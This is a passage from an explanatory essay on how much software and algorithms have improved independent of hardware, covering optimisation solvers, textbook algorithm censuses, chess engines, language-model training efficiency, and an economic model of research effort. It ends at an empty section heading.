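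Bixby's long-run figure has a related problem. He stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, so a direct comparison of the first and last versions could show a 700,000-fold gain only if the last version took about 0.04 seconds per problem. He probably multiplied the gains between successive versions, which can give a much larger total than a direct comparison. Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly and found an average gain of 67.9-fold. Doubling every 13 months would have produced a gain of about 28,000-fold over those 16 years. Hernandez and Brown also note that Bixby had a commercial reason to show rapid progress, although they thought his time limit made older solvers look better than they were.

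Three earlier studies, which Koch and colleagues summarise, allow a fairer comparison. Each used one company's solver and a geometric mean, a kind of average that a few enormous gains cannot dominate:

| CPLEX versions | Years | Average gain | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 11.0 | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 32 months |
| 5.0 to 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 17 months |
| 8.0 to 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 54 months |

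Progress on mixed-integer programs was apparently fastest around 2000, then slowed but did not stop. The three studies used different problems and time limits. The last figure is too low because the 2002 version ran out of time on 732 of 2,928 problems, but Koch's factor of 50 is partly due to modern hardware, since the new solvers could use eight processor cores and the old ones mostly used one. Doubling every several years is still substantial progress, about 22 per cent a year by Koch's figures.

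### Where the gains came from

The history of cutting planes helps to explain the burst around 2000. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* traces them to 1954, when Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson found suitable restrictions by hand for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Four years later Ralph Gomory invented a way to generate cuts automatically. Programs based on such methods performed poorly in the 1960s and 1970s, and vendors began to use the methods successfully only in the 1990s. The software version that introduced cutting planes on a large scale, along with supporting features, was almost ten times as fast as the one before it, a jump that Bixby's chart labels "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

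About 40 years therefore passed before a program made good use of Gomory's idea. Anyone judging progress by the software on sale in 1985 would have missed it, just as Edwards would have missed ownership types in 2014. A backlog of unused ideas can also run out. If vendors used up decades of theory in a few years, progress would probably slow afterwards, even if theorists were as productive as before.

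Most of the later improvements also reduce the number of nodes. In one of Koch's examples, the old software examined 28,354 nodes and took 32 hours on the old computer. The new software solved the problem at the first node, in under three seconds on a new computer. That is about 44,000 times as fast, and dividing by 20 for the hardware leaves a factor of more than 2,000 for the software. Another problem was solved only 57 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about three for the software.

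Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, attribute the progress since 2000 to decades of small improvements in many parts of the solver. The gains from separate features do not simply add up, because the parts also help one another. For example, when one presolving step removes some variables, another may be able to remove more.

Koch and colleagues do see signs of diminishing returns. In their experience, each new idea helps a smaller group of problems than the last, and five problems from a 2003 collection remain unsolved despite considerable effort. Faster computers would not help much either, since giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two let them solve only 14 more problems. Solving a problem that had been out of reach nearly always took a better algorithm.

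### Linear programs and graphics processors

The slowdown is clearer for linear programs. Bixby estimated that algorithms for them had become about a thousand times as fast in the 10 to 14 years before 2001, which implies a doubling time of 12 to 17 months. Koch and colleagues found a ninefold speedup over the next two decades, which implies a doubling time of more than six years. They also found that theory had advanced little, and that the old solvers could solve nearly all the same linear programs with enough time and memory.

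The two standard methods are the simplex method, from the 1940s, which moves from corner to corner of the region of possible plans, and interior-point methods, from the 1980s, which move through its middle. Both require long sequences of calculations in which each step depends on the one before, so they are poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020.

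Designers have since turned to first-order methods, which mostly multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, over and over. Each step improves the plan only slightly, but a GPU can carry out the steps quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025), in *cuPDLPx*, compared their new solver with cuPDLP, an earlier GPU solver, on the same model of GPU. The new one was 2.5 to 5 times as fast on one set of problems and 3 to 6.8 times as fast on another. They found that rewriting the program in C contributed only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain came from changes to the method, including longer steps and a better rule for deciding when to restart from the current plan.

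This gain took about two years, while the older methods took two decades to improve by a factor of nine. But new methods often improve quickly because their designers still have obvious improvements to make. First-order methods also stop once the error is small enough, for example one part in ten thousand, so their answers can be less precise. cuPDLPx and its predecessor ran on the same hardware, but comparisons between GPU and ordinary solvers usually use different machines. *cuPDLP-C* (2023), for example, tested GPU solvers on an expensive data-centre chip and ordinary ones on a desktop processor, so its results do not separate better software from faster hardware.

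### Old software on new machines

Koch and colleagues could test the old solvers on a modern computer, but the new solvers would not run on an old one. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran both kinds of test in 2020 with SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula "A or B, and not A, and not B" has no solution because it requires at least one of A and B to be true and both to be false. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so good solvers have to rule out most of them without trying them.

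*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment that three researchers called a "time leap challenge". They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems. By this measure, two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

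This is the strongest evidence from a single field against Vinge's logarithmic rule, because designers could still make a 1999 computer solve far more problems 20 years later. The new solvers did not benefit from modern processor features, since the old machine had none. But the experiment counts solved problems, so it does not show how many times faster the newer solvers were.

Katja Grace found a similar pattern in a 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming and SAT solvers. According to Hernandez and Brown, she concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the two rates match because faster hardware makes new algorithms practical. Grace warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, because people notice fields that improve quickly.

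### A census of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this bias by choosing problems before looking at their progress. They took 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science, roughly one for each area and decade since the 1960s, and listed the problems the textbooks treated as important. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms, which gave them 113 algorithm families, each containing all known algorithms that solve one defined problem exactly.

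They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the growth of the number of steps in the worst case. Some simple methods for sorting a list of n items take about n² steps, while better ones take about n log₂ n. For a million items, the calculation is:

n² = 1,000,000² = 1,000,000,000,000

n log₂ n ≈ 1,000,000 × 20 = 20,000,000

The better method takes about a fifty-thousandth of the steps, so at a billion steps a second it finishes in 0.02 seconds instead of nearly 17 minutes. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the census, Sherry and Thompson put the total improvement in hardware since 1978 at the same factor of 50,000. The better method's advantage grows with the length of the list, from about a hundredfold for a thousand items to over 30 millionfold for a billion.

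These calculations ignore constant factors. If the better method took 4n log₂ n steps, the gain for a million items would be a quarter as large. Sherry and Thompson could check this for 65 per cent of their algorithm families and found that constants had hardly affected the size of the gains. The exceptions include some matrix multiplication methods that are faster in theory but have such large constants that nobody seems to have written a working program for them.

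Nearly half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, but 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. These large gains usually came from replacing an algorithm whose number of steps grew exponentially, roughly doubling or worse with each added item, with one whose steps did not. For example, the number of possible orders for multiplying a series of matrices grows exponentially with the length of the series, but later algorithms find the order that needs the fewest calculations without trying them all.

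| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

For problems of size one million, the median algorithm family doubled in speed about every five years. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the families known by then and started 23 new ones, but both rates fell in later decades.

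The definition excludes many useful improvements, such as using less memory, running on several processors at once or performing better on typical problems. It also excludes replacing an exponential algorithm with a better exponential one, since both take too long on large problems in the worst case. By this standard, mixed-integer solvers have barely improved, because no known algorithm avoids exponential time on all their problems. Yet *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reports that the largest travelling salesman problem solved exactly grew from 42 cities in 1954 to 2,392 in 1987 and 109,399 in 2017. Faster computers helped, but they cannot make up for exponential growth on that scale alone. "Little or no improvement" in the census therefore means no better worst-case guarantee, and the programs in use may still have improved a great deal.

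### Where mathematics sets the limit

Some families of algorithms stopped improving because they had no room left to improve. The maximum subarray problem is to find, in a list of n numbers, the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest total. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 with a method that tried every run and took about n³ steps. Within two years he had reduced this to n², and Michael Shamos to n log n. By 1982 Jay Kadane had an algorithm that takes about n steps.

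Kadane's algorithm reads the list once and keeps track of the best run that ends at the current number. That run is either the current number alone or the current number added to the best run that ends at the previous number, whichever has the larger sum.

| Number in the list | −2 | 3 | −1 | 4 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run ending here | −2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The largest value in the second row is 6, which comes from the run 3, −1, 4. For a million numbers, the first method would need 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second. Kadane's algorithm would take a thousandth of a second at the same speed.

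No one has improved on its growth rate since, and no one can, because a program must read all n items to be certain of its answer, as it must when searching an unsorted list for a missing name. Every correct algorithm therefore takes at least n steps. Such a proof gives a lower bound, and an algorithm that matches it to within a constant factor is asymptotically optimal.

Sorting has a less obvious lower bound. Suppose a program can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time. Three items can be in six different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and the program needs at least three in the worst case. In general, n items can be in n! orders (1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n), so the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a standard method,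 never needs more than about 19 million, so no designer could cut its worst-case number of comparisons by more than 3 per cent.

Many textbook problems already have asymptotically optimal algorithms. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, cite work by Liu and others that found this to be true of around half of the problems studied. The abstract of *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk on the census, gives a share of nearly two thirds and calls it both a triumph for the field and a challenge for future progress. The two counts may use different lists of problems or come from different stages of the same research.

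Progress on those problems has stalled, but the limits of human designers did not cause the stall. The lower bounds also account for part of the decline since the 1970s. If half of all families can't be improved further, and designers keep improving the other half at the old rate of 34 per cent a decade, only 17 per cent of all families will improve each decade. Sherry and Thompson mention this explanation and two others, that the easier discoveries have already been made and that researchers have moved to approximate methods. They did not measure how much each contributed.

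Half of the families barely improved and half are optimal, but these are not the same families. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem improved enormously before they reached the mathematical limit. Algorithms for the travelling salesman problem did not improve by the census's definition, but no one has proved that the problem requires exponential time. Most computer scientists believe it does, because a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and every attempt to find one has failed. Without a proof, it is still hard to tell whether progress on such problems has reached a mathematical limit or a human one.

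A program that uses a provably optimal algorithm can still be slow, because the proof only limits how the number of steps grows with the size of the input and ignores constant factors. The matrix multiplication program in the previous section became 53,000 times as fast while doing essentially the same arithmetic.

### Accepting a small error

Designers can sometimes get around a lower bound by changing the problem. The proofs apply to exact answers, and many users would accept a slightly worse answer if it arrived sooner. An approximation algorithm gives such an answer with a guaranteed limit on its error. One algorithm for the travelling salesman problem takes about n³ steps for n stops and always finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues say that this approach can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, while an exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of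 processor time.

Li and colleagues studied how often approximation helps, using 118 problems that largely overlap with the earlier census. It has given significantly better running times for only about a fifth of them. Some problems can't be approximated because the answer is yes or no. But where approximation works, the gains can be huge. Between a quarter and a third of the problems that need exponential time or close to it have approximation algorithms that do not. Approximation also raises the share of problems that can be solved in about n steps from 35 to 43 per cent, which matters a great deal for very large data sets.

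Approximation algorithms also have limits. Some let the user choose the size of the error, but the number of steps can rise steeply as the error shrinks. If an algorithm takes n^(1 + 1/e) steps to get within a fraction e of the best answer, it needs n³ steps for an error of 50 per cent and n¹¹ for an error of 10 per cent. For a thousand items, that is a billion steps and 10³³ steps respectively. For other problems, there are lower bounds on the error itself. In the set cover problem, a program looks for the smallest number of groups that together include everyone. Researchers have shown that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed multiple of the best one, unless a widely held conjecture is false. Li and colleagues suspect that trained neural networks, which also give approximate answers, will often lack guarantees for the same reason.

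Improvements to exact algorithms peaked in the 1970s and those to parallel algorithms in the 1980s, but approximation algorithms have kept improving, with advances on 8 to 12 per cent of the problems in each decade since the 1970s. Counting only exact algorithms would therefore exaggerate the slowdown in algorithm design as a whole.

### Which fields get measured

The largest reported gains come from fields that people chose to measure because they were improving. In 2010, a council of scientists that advises the US President wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson explain that the council's evidence was a production-planning model described by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving the model would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Grötschel credited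 hardware with a factor of 1,000 and algorithms with a factor of 43,000. Algorithms alone therefore doubled the speed every year, while the median algorithm family in the census took five years to double it for problems of size one million.

Grace gave several reasons why such cases are likely to be unusual. Fields that progress quickly attract attention, a problem with a good measure of success is easier to improve, and the people who publish the figures may want their field to look successful. Solver benchmarks have similar biases. Vendors tune their programs on the public problem collections, which makes new versions look better than they are. The collections also contain mostly difficult problems, which show the largest gains, because nobody submits a problem that a solver finished instantly. But people also rarely write down problems that no current solver could handle, so the collections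 may miss some future progress.

The census reduces this bias but does not remove it. It included only problems that appeared in a textbook, had an exact definition and were the subject of at least one research paper. Textbook authors may also prefer problems with a history of clever solutions. If so, the share of neglected problems is higher in computing as a whole than in the census.

Solvers and SAT programs have kept improving on fixed hardware, so human designers have not reached a hard ceiling across all software. This holds even though researchers picked those fields for their success. That selection matters much more for the claim that ordinary software has stalled. The benchmarks and the census don't cover word processors or payroll systems, because such programs have no exact problem statement and no agreed score. Wirth and Lanier complained mostly about this kind of software.

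## What changed when programs were trained instead of written?

People wrote every step of the solvers and textbook algorithms that researchers have timed. For a trained program, people write a general formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers using data or trial and error. Samuel's checkers program adjusted 16 weights, while large language models have billions.

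Suppose a designer wants a program to tell dogs from cats. She supplies a goal, such as making as few mistakes as possible, and data, such as a million labelled photographs. She also chooses a structure, usually a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculations that each feed the next. The training procedure runs the network on a photograph, measures the error, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and moves on to the next photograph. After millions of corrections, the network can usually label photographs it was not trained on. The designer never has to write rules for distinguishing a dog from a cat, which nobody has managed to do well. As in Ashby's scheme, she has to state the goal exactly but does not need to know the solution.

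### Written and trained evaluation in chess

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs and free to use, allows a direct comparison because its developers replaced a hand-written component with a trained one. Like Samuel's program, it searches ahead and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. For years this function combined chess concepts chosen by experts, and the developers tuned it by having versions play thousands of games against each other.

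In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that scores chess positions from basic inputs instead of expert concepts. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on millions of positions, each with a score from a moderately deep search, so it learned to estimate quickly what a search would find. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network and runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

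Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The version with the network played 60,000 very fast games against the hand-written version, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing 27,264. Its score of 63 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo points. In a second test, with twice as much time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points. The network took longer to score each position. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the program could examine more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. The gain came from software, because the program played better on the same kind of machine while examining fewer positions.

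Stockfish's developers reported in 2021 that the program had gained at least 400 points in five years, or about 80 a year. The network was therefore worth roughly one year of ordinary progress at first. Its lead over the hand-written function had grown to about 250 points by August 2023, when the developers deleted that function, according to program documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post on the chess site Lichess. A lead of that size gives an expected score of 81 per cent.

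### Learning without human examples

Programs can also generate their own training data by playing against themselves. The forerunner was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. After each move, it adjusted its neural network to bring its earlier estimate of who would win closer to its later one. It played nearly as well as the best humans, and experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its play. Its strongest versions still used some features that Tesauro had designed.

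DeepMind's AlphaZero needed no such features. Silver and colleagues described it in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. During practice games, a search uses these estimates to find better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then shifts the network towards the search's choices and the actual results, which improves the next search. Starting from random play and the rules of chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. It won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

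AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips to generate its practice games and ran on different hardware from Stockfish in the match. It is therefore weaker evidence of progress on fixed hardware than the Stockfish test, but stronger evidence against the idea that a designer's knowledge limits a program. Samuel could give his program only the features he could define, whereas AlphaZero's designers did not have to define any chess concepts beyond the rules.

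It is harder to say how much of the long-run progress in computer chess came from better software. One approach is to run the same program at several speeds and measure how many rating points each doubling of speed adds. Suppose programs gain 900 points while computers double in speed ten times, and each doubling adds 60 points. Hardware then accounts for 600 points, twice as many as the 300 from software. In Grace's survey, which included chess, the ratio of hardware to software gains ranged from about two to one to an even split. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributed between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, to computing power.

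Such estimates assume that doubling hardware speed improves every program by the same amount. If better programs gain more from each doubling, part of the improvement comes from hardware and software together, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Researchers have found the same problem with language models.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a researcher in learning by trial and reward, argued from this history that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built their own knowledge into the programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale.

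If Sutton is right, people's knowledge of chess or speech does not limit what their programs can eventually do. But people still have to invent the search and learning methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that successful image-recognition networks depend on convolution, a structure people designed to let a network recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also choose and label the data.

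The two arguments are compatible, because Sutton wrote mostly about knowledge of the task and Brooks about knowledge of how to build a learner. Stockfish's network replaced expert knowledge of chess, but it was practical only because someone had devised a structure that a processor could update quickly. The limit may therefore have moved from people's ability to solve tasks to their ability to invent ways of learning. How much this matters depends on how often such inventions are needed.

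### Efficiency as computation saved

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. Designers can reduce the loss by training a larger model on more text, which takes more computation, or by improving the method. To separate the two, researchers compare how much computation different methods need to reach the same loss. If an old method needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new method is ten times as efficient. This resembles a fixed-hardware comparison, except that it holds the result constant and measures the computation needed.

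Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to experiments:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, then found the percentages that best matched the data. They concluded that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

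This trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, though the researchers did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The computation that developers used grew about a millionfold in the same period. In a separate analysis, larger models and more data explained 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and better methods explained the rest. The researchers also warned that some methods might save much more computation in large models than in small ones.

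### Many small ideas and one large one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas had produced these gains. They began with ablation experiments, putting an older component back into a modern system and measuring the difference. Their test model had 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards.

| Component | Computation saved by the newer version |
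|---|---|
| Rule that each unit in the network applies to its input | 1.17 times |
| Way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| Way of rescaling numbers between layers | 1.87 times |
| Schedule for changing the size of corrections during training | Under 1.05 times |
| Method of calculating the corrections | 1.87 times |

Even these modest savings cannot simply be multiplied together. The separate results for the first four components implied a combined saving of 3.43 times, but when Gundlach and colleagues put back all four older versions at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. An old component apparently works worse in a modern model than alongside other components from its own period. The researchers also found that papers introducing an improvement tended to report larger savings than later papers comparing several improvements.

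The change from LSTMs to Transformers was much more important. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can refer directly to every earlier word and, during training, process all the words of a text at once.

In the smallest models, the modern Transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM. In larger ones, which reached a lower loss, it was 26 times as efficient. For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove was roughly proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs more operations by a factor that grows in proportion to

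C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Ten times as much computation multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, and a million times as much multiplies it by about 200. A single idea therefore becomes more valuable as companies apply it on a larger scale, even if nobody improves it.

The second change of this kind corrected a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. With 100 times as much computation, the 2020 rule calls for a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule multiplies both by ten. Following the 2020 rule wastes little computation on small models, but it would waste almost nine tenths of it on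 models near the 2025 frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain over LSTMs of 21,400-fold for those frontier models. The Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of nearly ten. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to count them in doublings. The Transformer accounts for 9.7 of the 14.4 doublings, or 68 per cent, and the Chinchilla rule for about 23 per cent.

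### The gap they could not explain

For the period up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues first accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, which is smaller than the 2024 study's 22,000-fold gain by a factor of about 3.2. Their revised calculation gives a 3,360-fold gain, which raises that factor to 6.5. They suggest that better training data, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small improvements they did not test could explain the difference.

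The true gap may be larger, because the 22,000-fold figure covers nine years and theirs covers eleven. If the computation halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, or 13 times their first estimate and 28 times their revised one.

Their estimate is also very uncertain. They trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and extrapolated the results to 10²³, over a million times more. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers, and similar work on large LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain under every assumption they tried.

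Ho responded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, accepting that the earlier estimates, including his own, were probably misleading because they treated progress as a steady flow of new methods. He also cited Parker Whitfill's argument that Ho's 2024 study could have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. But he was wary of relying on one paper with such a long extrapolation. He noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily. His best guess for all software progress, including data, was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

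### Better data as design

Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most gains came from better data, though he saw signs that new model designs and training methods were starting to contribute more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested this idea by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scoring the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data produced a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs a 3.7-fold gain.

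These gains overlap, as the ablation results did. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Collecting and selecting data is also human design. The 2019 collection contained web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and approved. By 2025, engineers were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. This work requires some insight, but much of it is trial and error that a team can repeat with each new collection. The improvement may not continue indefinitely, because most of the collections in the experiment are selected from the same archive of the web. Large models may also benefit less from careful selection, since they have more capacity for mediocre text. The experiment also understates the value of model designs that save little computation but keep very large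 training runs from failing.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a program called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down: a factor of six from cheaper hardware, eight from better data, five from better learning methods, and 2.5 from fitting the program more closely to its hardware. The breakdown is only a plausibility check by an author with no experience of training language models, but it supports his view that, apart from the Transformer, core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

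### Dependence on rare inventions

Measured efficiency can rise steadily while designers discover very little, if most of the gain comes from a few ideas whose value grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network for each word. They estimate that this design doubles a Transformer's efficiency. If developers made no other design improvements but trained larger models every year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, but it would stay at exactly double that of an ordinary Transformer.

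Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) removes this effect from Gundlach's figures by holding computation constant. At 10¹⁸ operations, the gain between 2017 and 2025 falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, so efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the remaining gain also comes from the Transformer. But the figures may understate the value of mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two studies that found sevenfold and twentyfold savings, both of which increased with scale.

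The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew every year without its inventors having to become more capable. This weakens the premise that fixed human ability puts a fixed ceiling on software. The Transformer also did better than the LSTM with the same amount of computation, which counts against Vinge's rule that hardware alone determines the maximum effectiveness of software. But continued progress of this kind depends on more computation, and on somebody finding the next such idea when the current ones stop producing gains.

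Those ideas may depend less on exceptional designers than they seem to. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, so anyone who tried it would notice. Similarly, the mistake that the Chinchilla rule corrected was hard to detect until training runs became large enough for it to matter. Larger computers therefore make a good idea easier to recognise once somebody has tried it, but they help less in predicting when somebody will try the next one. Two examples in eight years are too few to estimate a rate.

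## What happens if the number and ability of designers stay fixed?

The time it takes to find another idea as useful as the Transformer presumably depends on how many people are looking and how able they are. The argument for a stall assumes that ability is fixed, and the number of designers can't rise forever. Charles Jones published economists' standard model of this relationship in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI, and the model suits any software whose efficiency people can measure.

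### Progress with constant effort

The model is a single equation:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of the best software for a task. If a new program needs half as much computation as the old one, A doubles. The left side, dA/dt, is how much A increases per year. R is research effort, meaning the number of designers weighted by their ability, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

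The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many designers make progress twice as fast, because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. If β is 0, constant effort produces a constant growth rate, and if β is negative, each discovery makes later ones easier.

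When R is constant, A^β rises by the same amount, βθR^λ, every year. Starting from A₀, efficiency after t years is therefore

A(t) = (A₀^β + βθR^λ × t)^(1/β)

If β is above zero, progress keeps slowing but never stops. Suppose β and λ are both 1, and A starts at 1 and initially grows by 40 per cent a year. A then gains 0.4 every year. After ten years A is 5, so a gain of 0.4 is only 8 per cent. The first doubling takes two and a half years, the second five and the third ten.

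Other values of β change how quickly growth fades. Each row below starts at the same 40 per cent:

| β | A after 10 years | Growth rate then | A after 100 years | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 13% | 441 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 41 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 4.4% | 9 | 0.5% |

Even in the bottom row, software ends up nine times as efficient on the same machine, though a user who saw only the last few years of that century might well say that software had stalled.

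If R grows at a steady rate n, the growth of A settles at a constant rate g. For that to happen, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so λn = βg, and

g = λn / β

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1 and effort grows by 20 per cent a year, efficiency also grows by 20 per cent a year. If hiring then stops and β is 1, efficiency growth falls below 7 per cent a year within ten years.

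Some recent progress has relied on very rapid hiring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a firm of a thousand people would within 20 years need more employees than there are people on Earth. Progress that depends on such growth must eventually slow unless something else can replace additional designers.

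### What a real stall would require

In this model, designers' ability affects how fast software improves but not how far it can improve. Doubling their ability has the same effect as doubling their number, and less able designers only take longer. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, similarly suggests measuring human effort by scale and quality, for example in quality-adjusted research years.

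Tadepalli thinks this treatment of ability is implausible for AI research. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If some discoveries are out of reach for anyone below a certain ability, adding more people or time won't produce them. The model assumes that there is no such hard ceiling, so it can't be used to refute the claim that there is one.

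One can add a ceiling by multiplying the right side of the equation by (1 − A/M), where M is the highest efficiency that designers can reach. Suppose M is 6, with β and λ still equal to 1 and initial growth still 40 per cent. After ten years A is about 3.8, compared with 5 without the ceiling. The two cases would be hard to tell apart because people measure software efficiency only roughly. After 50 years the difference is obvious, with A at 5.9 with the ceiling and 21 without it.

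The ceiling could come from human ability or from mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a routine already running at half its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency. A limit on one part of a program can also limit the speed of the whole program. If a program spends ten seconds on sorting and ten on everything else, and its sorting method is already optimal, improving the rest can at most double the program's speed.

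Falling effort can also cause a stall if it falls fast enough. In the example where A gains 0.4 in the first year, suppose effort shrinks by 10 per cent a year. The yearly gains shrink with it and add up to 4, so A never gets past 5. If effort instead fell to half its first-year level in the second year, a third in the third and so on, the gains would add up without limit. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams involves a stall caused by falling effort, since disappointed customers stop paying for progress. Such a stall could happen while designers were still far below any ceiling.

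### Are ideas getting harder to find?

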